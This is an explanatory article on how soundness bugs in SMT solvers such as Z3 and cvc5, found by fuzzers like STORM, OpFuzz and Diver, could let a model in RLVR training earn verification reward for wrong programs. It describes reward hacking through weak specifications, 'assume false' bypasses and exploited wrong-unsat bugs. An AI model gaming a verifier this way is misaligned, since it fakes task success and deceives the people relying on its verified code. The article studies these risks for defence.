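# Soundness bugs in SMT solvers as a reward exploit in reinforcement learning

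## How a solver's answer becomes a reward

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints has a solution. The constraints can involve integers, fixed-width machine words (bit-vectors), strings and other kinds of data. Program verifiers depend on these solvers. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both turn the question of whether a program meets its specification into constraints and pass them to the solver Z3. When Z3 reports that the constraints have no solution, the verifier accepts the program. Researchers now use that acceptance as a reward to train language models to write verified code.

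A soundness bug here means a defect that makes an SMT solver report "no solution" for constraints that have one. The verifier can then accept a wrong program as proved correct, and a model that wrote it would earn the same reward as for a correct one. Fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, has found many such bugs in Z3 and two other widely used solvers, CVC4 and its successor cvc5. Whether a model could find and exploit such a bug during training depends first on how the solver produces its answer and how that answer is then used.

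### Satisfiability and the three answers

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true. Whether it is satisfiable can depend on the background theory, which fixes what the symbols mean. For example, "x > 3 and x < 4" is satisfiable over the real numbers, since x = 3.5 works, but not over the integers.

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) defines a common language for putting such questions to solvers. The answer "sat" means that a solution exists, and the user can then ask for a model, which is a list of values that makes the formula true. The answer "unsat" means that no solution exists. A solver can also answer "unknown", and cvc5's documentation page *SMT Solver Outputs* gives two common reasons for this. The solver's method may be incomplete for that kind of problem (formulas with "for all" and "there exists" are a typical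 case), or the solver may have hit a limit on time or another resource.

### One program, right and wrong

The official guide to Dafny sets beginners the exercise of writing a method that returns the larger of two integers. One solution looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a && c >= b
{
  if a > b { c := a; } else { c := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, a statement that must hold whenever the method returns. The verifier uses the body and the postcondition to build a verification condition, a formula that is valid (true for all values) only if the program meets its specification. For `Max`, the condition is essentially that, for all integers a, b and c, if c is the value the body computes, then c ≥ a and c ≥ b.

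A solver searches for solutions and does not directly establish that something holds for all values. The verifier therefore sends it the negation:

(a > b → c = a) ∧ (a ≤ b → c = b) ∧ (c < a ∨ c < b)

The first two parts describe the body, and the last part states that the postcondition fails. Any solution would be a counterexample, an input for which the method violates the postcondition. No solution exists here. If a > b, then c = a, so c is neither less than a nor less than b. If a ≤ b, then c = b, and again neither inequality can hold. The correct answer is unsat, and the program passes.

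Now suppose that the programmer, or a language model, writes `a < b` where `a > b` should stand. The method then returns the smaller number, and the formula becomes:

(a < b → c = a) ∧ (a ≥ b → c = b) ∧ (c < a ∨ c < b)

With a = 0 and b = 1, the body returns c = 0, which is less than b. All three parts of the formula are true, so the correct answer is sat and the verifier rejects the program. If the solver wrongly returned unsat, the verifier would accept the program, and in training the incorrect program would receive full reward.

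Real queries are longer. Dafny produces its Z3 queries through an intermediate system called Boogie, and Verus uses two intermediate languages of its own. Verus accepts a function only if Z3 returns unsat for every query the function generates, so a wrong function with several failing queries would pass only if Z3 wrongly returned unsat for each of them.

### Why a wrong "unsat" is hard to notice

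For the faulty `Max`, the solver can return the model a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, and anyone can put these numbers into the formula and see that it is true. A bare unsat gives no such values to check. It means that no possible values make the formula true, and with mathematical integers there are infinitely many possibilities; even two 64-bit machine words give 2^128 pairs. Philipp (2026) writes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that after an unsat "there is nothing to inspect". Some solvers can also write out a proof certificate, a record of the steps that led to unsat, for a second program to check. Dafny and Verus do not ordinarily ask for one, so their favourable verdict rests on an unsat that nobody can check by looking at it.

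*Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Christakis and colleagues, 2020) classifies solver errors by comparing a formula's true status with the solver's output. It calls only a wrong unsat "critical", partly because it can make a verifier accept incorrect code and partly because the other errors are easier to guard against. For instance, a user can catch a wrong sat by evaluating the formula under the model the solver returns. *DIVER* (Kim, So and Oh) adds the case in which the solver correctly returns sat but supplies a model that does not satisfy the formula. The table shows how each error affects a reward that depends on a verifier such as Dafny or Verus.

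| Error | True status of the formula | Solver's output | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unsat | satisfiable | unsat | a wrong program can earn full reward |
| Wrong sat | unsatisfiable | sat | a correct program loses its reward |
| Invalid model | satisfiable | sat, with values that do not fit | none; the rejection is right, the counterexample misleading |
| Unknown | either | unknown | a correct program loses its reward |
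| Crash | either | none | a correct program loses its reward |

Only a wrong unsat produces a false "verified" by itself. A crash or an unknown would do so only if the surrounding software treated a missing answer as a success, which would be a bug in that software.

The program accepted after a wrong unsat may still be correct. Dafny reasons about a method call using only the called method's postcondition, not its body. The guide to Dafny illustrates this with an absolute-value method whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. A caller that asserts `Abs(3) == 3` fails verification, even though the assertion is true with the usual body. The query has a solution because a method that always returns 0 would also meet the specification. If a solver wrongly returned unsat there, Dafny would accept a correct program based on a faulty proof.

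### Where a solver can go wrong

Most SMT solvers combine a search over true and false with specialised modules for arithmetic, strings and so on. The search part at first treats every comparison as an unexplained true-or-false letter. For the correct `Max` it might propose that a > b, c = a and c < a are all true, which is consistent as far as the letters go. The arithmetic module rejects the proposal, because c cannot both equal a and be less than a, and returns this fact as a lemma, a new constraint that the search must respect from then on. Three more lemmas of the same sort finish the job:

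- a > b, c = a and c < b cannot all hold.
- c = b and c < b cannot both hold.
- a ≤ b, c = b and c < a cannot all hold.

After that the search has no combination left to propose, and the solver returns unsat.

A solver can wrongly return unsat only if it rules out every solution. For the faulty `Max`, suppose that the arithmetic module wrongly derived that a < b, c = a and c < b cannot all hold. That lemma would discard the counterexample a = 0, b = 1, but a = 1, b = 0 would remain, since the method returns 0 there too. The search would run out of proposals and return unsat only if there were a matching error for the case a ≥ b.

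Preprocessing can do that in one stroke. Before the search begins, the solver rewrites the formula into simpler forms, introduces auxiliary symbols and replaces general statements with particular instances, and a faulty rewrite can turn a satisfiable formula into a contradiction. Mansur and colleagues give a very small case from Z3. The formula

¬B ∧ ¬(¬A ∧ B) ∧ A

has the solution A true, B false. Z3 returned unsat for it when instructed to apply one particular simplification procedure. The shorter formula ¬B ∧ A means exactly the same and did not trigger the bug. So the form of a query can matter as well as its meaning, and that bears on which program texts could set off a bug through a verifier.

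Mansur and colleagues report two other Z3 bugs, both in the specialised modules. In one, Z3 misapplied Gomory's cut, which adds inequalities to rule out fractional solutions while keeping the whole-number ones. The input violated one of the technique's basic assumptions. In the other, the string module failed to assert a length constraint that followed from a pattern the string had to match. According to one of the module's developers, this bug had existed for a long time, even though other fuzzers built for string solvers had been testing the module.

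### From the verdict to the training signal

Reinforcement learning gives a model, called the policy, a numerical reward for each output and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. When developers train chatbots on human preferences, a second, learned model usually supplies the reward. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing that second model with a verification function. The function might run unit tests, compare a number with the known answer to a math problem, or call a program verifier.

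Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the arrangement for Dafny. The policy receives a prompt x with a programming task and its formal specification, and writes a completion y. A script inserts y into a template and runs Dafny on the result. The run ends in one of five ways: a parse error, a compile error, a verification error, a timeout, or "verified". In its simplest form the reward is

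r(x, y) = 1 if the outcome is "verified", and 0 otherwise.

Training then raises the average of r over the policy's outputs. Tan sampled eight completions for each prompt and scored each against its group's average, so that a verified completion among failures became more likely and the failures less likely. Tan's actual reward also gave 0.1 to programs that compiled and passed some checks against cheating but did not verify. The method is attractive because it needs no human labels and no learned judge. One of Tan's runs made an estimated 199,662 calls to Dafny, far too many verdicts to review by hand.

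A solver's unsat thus becomes a reward of 1, whether or not the unsat is correct. Tan notes that a "verified" outcome establishes only that the program meets the specification it was given, which may differ from what the task's author intended. Even that guarantee holds only if Dafny translated the program correctly and Z3 answered correctly.

### Where a false "verified" can enter

A false acceptance is a positive verdict on a wrong output. It can arise in six places between the programmer's intention and the reward, listed here in the order a program passes through them.

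1. The specification. The postcondition of `Max` does not require the result to be one of the two inputs, so a method that returns |a| + |b| meets it without computing a maximum. In *Re:Form* (2025), where a model wrote Dafny specifications for given code, the model earned the verification reward with specifications so weak that they passed trivially. Tan calls the exploitation of weak specifications by a program-writing model specification hacking.

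2. A verification bypass. Verifiers have language features for taking something on trust. After `assume false` in Dafny, the verifier has a contradiction among its premises, and every later condition follows from it. Training set-ups commonly filter for this. *SpecRL* (2026), another system for training models to write specifications, gives zero reward to any candidate that contains an `assume` statement or alters the original implementation.

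3. The front end, the part of a verifier that translates source code and specification into solver queries. Philipp reports three bugs in a version of Verus from October 2026 that let ordinary code, with no bypass in it, prove a false postcondition. In one of them, a procedure for evaluating expressions treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal.

4. The solver, through a wrong unsat. Philipp found that Z3 in its default configuration returned unsat for a small problem about finite sets: B is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, B contains 0, and the union of B with itself has four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution. Verus never produces queries about finite sets in this theory, so the bug does not endanger it, and for any solver bug one has to ask whether a verifier's queries can reach it.

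5. The proof checker, in set-ups that demand a proof certificate and run a second program over it. Philipp describes an existing checker that accepted, as proof of a contradiction, a step with no justification at all.

6. The code that reports the verdict. Philipp tested a verified checker by swapping the commands with which it ended after success and after failure. The altered program still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. In RLVR the script that reads the verifier's output and assigns the 1 or the 0 belongs here too.

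With a weak specification, a bypass or a front-end error, the formula that reaches the solver is unsatisfiable, so the solver answers correctly and a better solver would not help. The solver's answer is false only in the fourth case.

Because of that difference, the usual safeguards can miss a program that passes because of a solver bug. Tan counts a completion as a strict success if it verifies, leaves the protected parts of the specification unchanged and contains none of the forbidden constructs. Tan defines the "hack rate" as the share of verified completions that fail this stricter test. A program that verified because of a solver bug could still meet the other two conditions, in which case it would count as a strict success and would not be included among the hacks.

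## What fuzzing campaigns found in Z3 and cvc5

A policy can exploit a wrong unsat only if the solver has a bug that produces one and the policy's programs can trigger it. Most public evidence on how many such bugs exist comes from fuzzing and is fairly recent. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) report that nearly all earlier soundness bugs were discovered through applications that used the solvers, not through testing tools. Z3's public bug tracker received fewer than 150 reports of soundness bugs between April 2015 and October 2019, and CVC4's received fewer than 50 between July 2010 and October 2019. Over about the next year, their fuzzer found 157 confirmed soundness bugs in Z3 and 27 in CVC4.

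Winterer and colleagues use "soundness bug" for both a wrong sat and a wrong unsat, and their total for all bugs also includes crashes. The published totals are therefore higher than the number of wrong unsats, the only errors that matter here.

### The missing answer key

Generating random formulas is easy, but a tester also needs a test oracle, a way to tell when the solver's answer is wrong. A crash is obvious, but a wrong unsat looks the same as a correct one, and nobody knows the right answer for a newly generated formula. FuzzSMT, an early fuzzer that generated formulas from scratch, therefore mostly found crashes.

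Kim and colleagues sort the remedies into two families. In differential testing, the tester gives the same formula to several solvers and looks for disagreement. The formulas can take any form, as long as all the solvers support the features used. However, a disagreement doesn't show which solver is wrong, and the method misses errors that all the solvers share. In oracle-guided testing, the tester constructs formulas whose satisfiability is known in advance. This requires only one solver, but the rules that keep the satisfiability known limit which formulas the tester can produce.

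### Building formulas around a known solution

STORM, the fuzzer of Mansur and colleagues, relies on the fact that statements that are all true under the same values cannot contradict one another. It breaks an existing formula, called the seed, into parts, chooses a value for every variable, and works out which parts are true under those values. It then combines parts at random with "and" and "not", tracking whether each combination is true or false. To make a new formula, it selects some of these combinations and asserts the true ones and the negations of the false ones.

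The seed x > 3 ∧ x < 4, which has no solution over the integers, shows how this works. With x = 5, the part x > 3 is true, while x < 4 and the whole conjunction are false. STORM could then assert

x > 3, ¬(x < 4), ¬(x > 3 ∧ x < 4).

All three statements hold for x = 5, so the new formula is satisfiable even though the seed was not. A solver that returns unsat for it has made the error that matters for a verifier. STORM does not test for wrong sat results, so all the critical bugs it reports are wrong unsat results.

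STORM keeps the smallest parts of the seed, such as x > 3, and changes only the logical structure around them. It exposed the bug in Z3's string module mentioned earlier by turning a seed that required two conditions at once into a formula that required at least one of them. Keeping the smallest parts also makes the formulas realistic. A Z3 developer who received one of the bug reports mistook the formula for the output of a tool he had written during his doctorate.

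Semantic Fusion (2020), implemented in a tool called YinYang, joins two formulas of the same known status. Suppose the seeds are x > 0 and y > 1, both satisfiable. The tool introduces a new variable z to stand for x + y and can then write z − y in place of x:

(z − y > 0) ∧ (y > 1)

Combining any solutions of the two seeds and setting z to x + y gives a solution of the fused formula. If both seeds are unsatisfiable, the tool joins them with "or" and adds the equation z = x + y. This equation forces z − y to equal x, so neither side of the "or" can become true. Semantic Fusion can therefore detect a wrong sat as well as a wrong unsat.

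Kim and colleagues wanted to alter formulas more freely and still know the answer. Their fuzzer Diver starts from a satisfiable seed and one of its solutions. It replaces some part of the seed with a random expression of the same type and keeps the result only if the old solution still satisfies it. Their example is

0 ≤ y ∧ x = 2 + y, with the solution x = 3, y = 1.

Diver might replace the first y with (y − 1)/x. Under the old solution this expression equals 0, and 0 ≤ 0 is true, so the mutant is satisfiable. Most random replacements would make the formula false under that solution, so Diver first calculates which values each part can take while keeping the formula true. The first y can take any value from 0 upwards, so Diver picks it for replacement with a probability of about 0.29. The 2 must stay 2, so Diver picks it with a probability of 0.0003.

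In one case Diver replaced two conditions in a string formula with two new ones, and cvc5 then returned unsat although the old solution still satisfied the new formula. The new conditions used a function that overwrites part of a string. Only cvc5 supports this function, so comparing its answer with another solver's could not have revealed the error.

### Swapping operators and comparing solvers

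OpFuzz, the fuzzer of Winterer and colleagues, does not try to know the answer. It replaces one operator in a seed with another that accepts the same types of input and returns the same type of result, which they call type-aware operator mutation. For instance, ">" can become "=", since both compare numbers and yield true or false, but it cannot become "+". They work through a case with one real variable, a:

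1. The seed is 2a/a > a·a > 1. It is satisfiable. With a = 1.2 it reads 2 > 1.44 > 1.
2. OpFuzz replaces ">" with "=", which gives 2a/a = a·a = 1. This formula is unsatisfiable. If a is not zero, the left-hand term is 2, not 1. If a is zero, the middle term is 0, not 1.
3. OpFuzz then replaces the multiplication in a·a with a division, which gives 2a/a = a/a = 1. A non-zero a still fails, but a = 0 now works. Both fractions become 0/0, and the SMT-LIB standard lets the result of a division by zero take any value, including 1.

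Z3 returned unsat for the last formula, which was satisfiable. Two small changes had switched the status from satisfiable to unsatisfiable and back, and OpFuzz had kept no record of either change. OpFuzz only compares the answers of two solvers and saves the formula if they differ or if one solver crashes.

OpFuzz is 212 lines of Python. Winterer and colleagues ran it on Z3 and CVC4 from September 2019 to September 2020, mainly with seeds from the public SMT-LIB benchmark collection, and typically made 200 to 400 successive swaps per seed. The unmutated seeds very rarely triggered a bug, as expected, since the yearly solver competition draws on the same collection. Mansur and colleagues also found that none of their unmutated seeds revealed any of the new bugs. TypeFuzz, a successor to OpFuzz, inserts newly generated expressions of a fitting type, so it isn't limited to the operators and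 terms already in the seed.

### Working through the smallest formulas

Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, searched for bugs systematically instead of at random. Their tool, ET, takes a grammar (a set of rules for forming expressions in one theory) and lists the formulas it allows in order of size. It gives each formula to several solvers and compares their answers. The method assumes that most bugs can be triggered by small inputs, which random fuzzers may skip. They wrote eight grammars, covering Booleans, integers, reals, mixed integers and reals, bit-vectors, arrays, floating-point numbers and strings. The basic versions have two variables, two constants and one assertion. For the bug hunt, they set the limits at five variables and two assertions.

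One of the formulas they found asks for an integer a with

tan(sin(sin(a))) > a.

The value a = −1 satisfies it, since the left-hand side is then about −0.92, but the version of cvc5 under test returned unsat. According to Winterer and Su, no user, unit test or other fuzzing campaign had found the error. cvc5 also wrongly returned unsat for a formula that requires a = 0 and b = cos(a), which a = 0 and b = 1 satisfy. That bug was present from CVC4 1.8, released in June 2020, to cvc5 0.0.7, which Winterer and Su date to May 2022.

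### How many of the bugs are wrong unsats

The table shows the number of confirmed bugs, except in Diver's row, which shows the number of new bugs. Developers had confirmed 21 of those when Kim and colleagues wrote. The YinYang figures come from a comparison by Winterer and colleagues.

| Fuzzer | Solvers tested | Bugs of all kinds | Wrong sat or wrong unsat | Wrong unsat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
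| STORM (Mansur and colleagues) | Z3, CVC4 and five others | not reported | 29 | 29 |
| YinYang (Semantic Fusion) | Z3, CVC4 | 48 | 30 | not separated |
| OpFuzz (Winterer and colleagues) | Z3, CVC4 | 819 | 184 | not separated |
| Diver (Kim and colleagues) | Z3, cvc5, dReal | 25 | 12 | 12 |
| ET (Winterer and Su) | Z3, cvc5 | 84 | 13 | not separated |

OpFuzz has by far the largest total. Winterer and colleagues reported 1,092 bugs in the year of their campaign, and the total credited to operator mutation has since risen to 1,254. Developers had confirmed 819 bugs by the end of that year and fixed 685 of them. Of the 819, 501 were crashes, 102 were invalid models, and 22% were wrong sat or unsat answers. For ET, the share of wrong answers was 15%, because Winterer and Su also counted 31 performance bugs, where a solver timed out on a formula it should have solved.

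STORM and Diver provide the only firm counts of wrong unsats. Mansur and colleagues ran STORM on seven solvers with more than 190,000 seeds and found 29 wrong unsats, of which 23 were in Z3 and its variants, four in Yices2, two in MathSAT5 and none in CVC4. Developers had fixed 19 of the 29 by publication. Kim and colleagues ran Diver on each of their solvers for four to five months and found six wrong unsats in Z3, four in cvc5 and two in dReal, a solver for real arithmetic. Developers had confirmed nine of the twelve, and the other three were all in Z3's handling of non-linear real arithmetic, where variables are multiplied together.

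The OpFuzz bugs that Winterer and colleagues describe in detail at least show that wrong unsats were common. Eight of them are soundness bugs, of which five are wrong unsats, two are wrong sats, and one has a description that contradicts itself. In Winterer and Su's paper, four of the six soundness bugs with a worked formula are wrong unsats. Both sets of examples are illustrations rather than random samples, so their proportions can't be assumed to hold for the totals.

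The example with the contradictory description concerns bit-vectors. The operation "xnor" compares two bits and gives 1 if they are equal. With three inputs, the solver should apply it to the first two and then to the result and the third. Z3 instead computed the "exclusive or" of all three inputs and negated the result. The two methods agree for two inputs but always give opposite bits for three. With three 1s, for example, the correct result is 1 and Z3's was 0. The formula that exposed the bug stated that xnor(a, b, c) equals xnor(xnor(a, b), c). Winterer and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but they also call Z3's answer of unsat incorrect. The formula is true for all values of a, b and c, so the unsat they report was wrong. The error was in the rewriter, the component that simplifies formulas before the search begins, and the fix changed 17 lines.

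### Optional components and difficult theories

Fuzzers also test parts of a solver that ordinary users never enable. A bug there can affect training only if the verifier enables the same part. STORM found 23 bugs in Z3 and its variants: eleven in Z3 itself, six in an optional string solver, five in a new arithmetic solver that Mansur and colleagues tested before its release, and one in a development branch. Some of the bugs in Z3 itself also required unusual instructions to trigger, including the one behind the small Boolean formula described earlier.

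Of the 819 confirmed bugs that OpFuzz found, 489 appeared in the solvers' default modes. A comparison table in the OpFuzz paper lists 125 of the 184 soundness bugs as default-mode bugs, but this count may be unreliable because the table's default-mode totals for bugs of all kinds do not match the breakdown elsewhere in the paper. Eight of the 25 bugs that Diver found occurred in default mode, but Kim and colleagues do not say how many of the eight were wrong unsats.

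ET's results for Z3 are more reassuring. Only two of the 13 soundness bugs it found were in Z3, and both needed non-default settings. In one, an experimental new core returned unsat for a formula that any negative integer satisfies. In the other, Z3 returned a wrong sat, but only after the testers had disabled certain rules about bit-vector equality. Since Dafny and Verus both rely on Z3, this matters more than the eleven soundness bugs in cvc5.

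Some theories also had many more soundness bugs than others. About two thirds of the 157 soundness bugs that the OpFuzz campaign found in Z3 involved strings (56) or non-linear arithmetic (about 50). Linear arithmetic on its own, the kind needed to verify `Max`, accounted for 14, and bit-vectors for 10. These counts partly reflect how often each theory was tested, because OpFuzz picked seeds at random and so tested theories with more benchmark formulas more often.

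The developers' fixes suggest where errors tend to arise. Winterer and colleagues matched 377 fixes in Z3 and 101 in CVC4 to individual bugs. Judging by the files changed, non-linear arithmetic and the rewriters were weak spots in both solvers. Many of the fixes of up to ten lines handled a corner case that the developers had overlooked. In one example, Z3 ignored the last item in a list of values that all had to differ, and the developer fixed this by deleting two characters. Bugs can also come from the mathematics that the code implements. Kim and colleagues found that cvc5 had used an invalid lemma about strings for two years. The lemma assumed a fixed length for an auxiliary symbol that the solver could also introduce for other purposes, so even a correct implementation of it could produce wrong answers.

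Interactions between components also cause bugs. A Yices2 developer told Mansur and colleagues that one bug was an obvious mistake in a little-used part of preprocessing. Another was much harder to trace because it came from a combination of features and an optimisation rather than from any one module. Six of the 29 bugs STORM found appeared only in the results for incremental mode, in which a program adds and removes constraints between related queries and the solver reuses earlier work.

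### Whether the solvers have matured

Winterer and Su conclude that both solvers have greatly matured. To measure this, they ran 61 releases of Z3, CVC4 and cvc5, dating from November 2016 to March 2024, on one million formulas from each of the eight grammars, for a total of 488 million solver calls. Fewer formulas triggered bugs over the years in both solvers. String formulas had triggered no bugs for many releases, although strings had long been one of the least reliable theories. They write that the benefits of the other fuzzers seem to have leveled off.

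The trend is good evidence that the solvers now handle small formulas better, but weaker evidence about bugs in general. A single bug can make dozens of formulas fail, so one fix can make the curve drop sharply. Winterer and Su had also used ET to find bugs in the development versions, and developers had fixed some of them before the later releases came out, so those releases were bound to do better on formulas of this kind. The study also checked every version of Z3 against the newest cvc5, and every version of CVC4 and cvc5 against the newest Z3, so an error shared by a tested release and its reference would not appear in the counts.

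New code can also introduce new bugs. ET found almost twice as many bugs in cvc5 as in Z3, counting performance bugs, and Winterer and Su suggest that the extensive changes between CVC4 and cvc5 may partly explain the difference. CVC4 had once seemed more reliable than Z3. STORM found no wrong unsat results in it, and Winterer and colleagues described it as very stable before they found 27 soundness bugs in it.

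CAST, a fuzzer from 2026, found 42 bugs in 90 days, 12 of them soundness issues. OpFuzz found 184 soundness bugs in a year, or about 45 per 90 days, so CAST found them at roughly a quarter of that rate. The two campaigns differed in method and effort, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the decline. It is consistent with soundness bugs becoming rarer, though a new way of generating formulas still finds them.

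A training setup that runs an older version of Z3 still has the bugs that later releases fixed, and the public bug tracker often contains a short formula that triggers them. In the OpFuzz campaign, 90% of the formulas for bugs that the researchers reported and developers fixed were smaller than 600 bytes after the researchers removed everything irrelevant.

### How much the fuzzers miss

Mansur and colleagues directly tested how much a fuzzer misses. They collected 21 critical bugs that other people had reported in CVC4, Yices2 and Z3 over the three months ending in February 2020 and that developers had since fixed. They then ran STORM on the affected versions. It rediscovered six of the bugs: four of 14 in Z3, one of six in CVC4 and the only one in Yices2. STORM's failure to find new bugs in CVC4 therefore did not mean that there were none, since others had reported six in that solver within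 a few months.

During those three months STORM also found ten critical bugs that were not among the 21. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two samples, and the same method can estimate the number of bugs. If two independent searches find 21 and 16 bugs, with six in common, the estimated total is 21 × 16 / 6 = 56, of which 31 would be known. The method's assumptions do not hold well for solvers. Some bugs are easier for any tool to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Tools designed to produce different kinds of formula have less overlap, which makes it too high. The estimate also applies only to the solvers of early 2020.

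Kim and colleagues compared Diver with five earlier fuzzers, among them STORM, OpFuzz, TypeFuzz and the tool for Semantic Fusion. They gave each fuzzer the seeds from which Diver had found its 25 bugs and ran it 30 times for an hour per seed. Together the five found seven of the 25 bugs, and none of the 12 wrong unsats. The test favoured Diver because it used only seeds on which Diver had succeeded. Four of the 12 bugs required functions specific to one solver, which differential testing cannot handle. The older tools also missed the other eight, which needed no such functions.

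Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute, also does not show how many bugs remain. Winterer and colleagues made 300 mutants from each of 1,000 seeds. The seeds alone covered 33.2% of the lines in Z3, and adding the mutants raised this to only 33.5%, yet mutants of this kind exposed hundreds of bugs that the seeds had not. The same lines can work correctly for one formula and fail for another, so even high coverage would not rule out further bugs.

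Finding a bug can take little computation. In Winterer and Su's study of old and new releases, 80% of the bugs appeared within the first 51,000 formulas and 99% within the first 120,000. One of Tan's training runs made about 200,000 calls to Dafny, so the number of attempts alone doesn't rule out a policy hitting a bug. But a fuzzer can send any formula to the solver, whereas a policy writes programs, and the verifier's front end determines the form of the resulting formulas.

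That difference limits what can be inferred about training from the bug counts. Neither Diver's seeds nor ET's grammars contained "for all" or "there exists", which verifiers commonly use to describe arrays, functions and other parts of a program. OpFuzz did test formulas containing them. The category that combines them with linear integer arithmetic and functions of unspecified meaning accounted for four of the 157 soundness bugs in Z3, and the published count does not separate wrong "unsat" answers from wrong "sat" answers.

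## Language models and AI agents that search for solver bugs

STORM, OpFuzz and ET follow rules that people wrote, and they don't learn from their results which formulas are likely to expose a bug. A policy in training does learn from its results, and it starts with whatever it already knows about solvers. Philipp argues that an agent rewarded for passing a verifier "has every reason to find such bugs". The evidence on whether it could find them comes mostly from projects that used learning systems or language models to look for them.

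### Rewarding disagreement between solvers

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to fuzzing before they applied language models to it. Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing*, trained an agent to choose changes to a program's input and computed its reward from how the program ran, but they did not work on SMT solvers. Scott, Mora and Ganesh (2020), in *BanditFuzz*, presented what they believe was the first fuzzer for SMT solvers to use machine learning.

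BanditFuzz treats fuzzing as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Here the choices are grammatical constructs, such as floating-point addition or square root. In each round BanditFuzz puts a construct into the current formula, runs the solvers and records a reward of 1 or 0. One of its methods for choosing the construct is Thompson sampling:

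1. For each construct, it keeps a probability distribution over the construct's unknown success rate. This is a Beta distribution with two parameters: α is one more than the number of rewards so far, and β is one more than the number of failures.
2. It draws a random value from each distribution and picks the construct with the highest value.
3. It adds 1 to that construct's α after a reward, or to its β after a failure.

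Suppose that square root has earned a reward in three of four attempts and addition in none of four. Their distributions are Beta(4, 2) and Beta(1, 5), with means of about 0.67 and 0.17. Square root will usually get the higher value in the next draw, but addition sometimes will, so BanditFuzz keeps trying constructs that have earned few or no rewards so far.

BanditFuzz has two modes with different rewards. In performance mode, it rewards constructs that make a target solver slow compared with a reference solver. According to a University of Waterloo seminar announcement, if one solver fails on a formula that fits on a screen and a competitor solves it quickly, the likely cause is a programming error, not the difficulty of the problem. In bug-finding mode, BanditFuzz rewards constructs that make the two solvers disagree about whether the formula is satisfiable.

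Using BanditFuzz, Scott and colleagues found about 1,700 formulas on which solvers disagreed. About 1,600 came from comparing Z3, CVC4, MathSAT and Colibri on floating-point arithmetic, and 110 from comparing two builds of one of Z3's string solvers. BanditFuzz found up to 81% more such formulas than random, mutation-based and evolutionary fuzzing in the same time. Many of the formulas may share a cause, and a disagreement can come from a wrong sat as well as a wrong unsat. Still, the advantage over the other methods suggests that even a very simple learner can learn which constructs tend to trigger errors.

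Later work focused on solver speed. Scott and colleagues presented their 2020 version as a performance fuzzer. In 2023 Dunkelau and colleagues adapted the method to ProB, a tool for checking formal models, and again looked for differences in solving time.

### A model that writes the test generators

Some earlier tools had language models write whole formulas, but about half were invalid and the constant calls to the model were expensive. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) instead used GPT-4 once for each theory, to write a program that generates expressions.

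Once4All gives GPT-4 a theory's documentation and asks for a grammar, which GPT-4 then turns into a Python program that produces random true-or-false expressions. The first version of the program often makes mistakes. For example, a bit-vector grammar may not require two numbers to have the same width before they are added. Once4All draws 20 sample expressions, checks whether at least one solver can parse each of them, and sends any error messages back to GPT-4, which revises the program. This repeats for up to ten rounds. In difficult theories such as finite fields, the share of valid formulas was often below 30% before this correction and above 80% afterwards.

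GPT-4 plays no part in the fuzzing itself. Once4All takes an existing formula, removes some of its smallest parts and fills the gaps with expressions from the generators. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a seed about an integer T:

T = 0 ∨ T < 1

Removing both parts leaves a skeleton of two blanks joined by "or". The integer generator supplies the condition that int0 mod 3 is divisible by 3, and the string generator supplies the condition that str0 is empty. Once4All replaces int0 with the seed's own variable T and obtains:

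(T mod 3 is divisible by 3) ∨ (str0 = "")

The example is adapted from a formula that crashed cvc5. Once4All runs each new formula on both solvers and looks for crashes or differing answers. If only one solver supports a feature, it compares different versions of that solver. When one answer is sat and the other is unsat, it checks whether the values returned with the sat answer make the formula true.

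The seeds were about 3,700 formulas that had triggered bugs in the past, excluding any that still triggered bugs. When Sun and colleagues ran the generators without skeletons from these formulas, the generators covered less of the solvers' code and found only some of the bugs. One cvc5 bug disappeared when a "there exists" was removed from the formula, even though its variable appeared nowhere else and it added nothing to the formula's meaning.

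Once4All produced about ten million formulas, 727 of which triggered bugs. After removing apparent duplicates, Sun and colleagues reported 45 bugs to the developers.

| Type of bug | Z3 | cvc5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Invalid model | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong sat or wrong unsat | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All reported bugs | 27 | 18 | 45 |

Developers confirmed 43 of the 45 reported bugs and fixed 40. The other two reports, both about Z3, were duplicates. Sun and colleagues say their breakdown by type covers the confirmed bugs, but it adds up to 45, so it must include the duplicates. Only two to four of the confirmed bugs are therefore soundness bugs, the kind that matters in training, and they do not separate wrong unsats from wrong sats.

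Most of the bugs affected only the development versions of the solvers, and one had been introduced in the previous patch. Three of the Z3 bugs, however, had been present for over six years. A training setup that used a released version of Z3 would have avoided most of the new bugs but not those three.

Replacing GPT-4, an old model by 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar code coverage and a similar number of bugs, probably because the model's task was to turn documentation into code, not to reason about where a solver might fail. The model also received only error messages about invalid expressions, with no feedback on which expressions had exposed bugs. Sun and colleagues suggest feedback from code coverage or solver disagreements as future work.

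*OptionFuzz* uses a language model to help choose which solver options to test together. Z3 and cvc5 have many options, and testing every combination would take far too long. The model reads the documentation and identifies related options with 95.23% accuracy. The fuzzer then tests only combinations of related options, which reduces the number of combinations by 70.11%. It found 34 bugs, of which developers had fixed 20, and five received CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for security vulnerabilities. The published total does not separate wrong unsats from other bugs.

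### Agent-built tools and independent oracles

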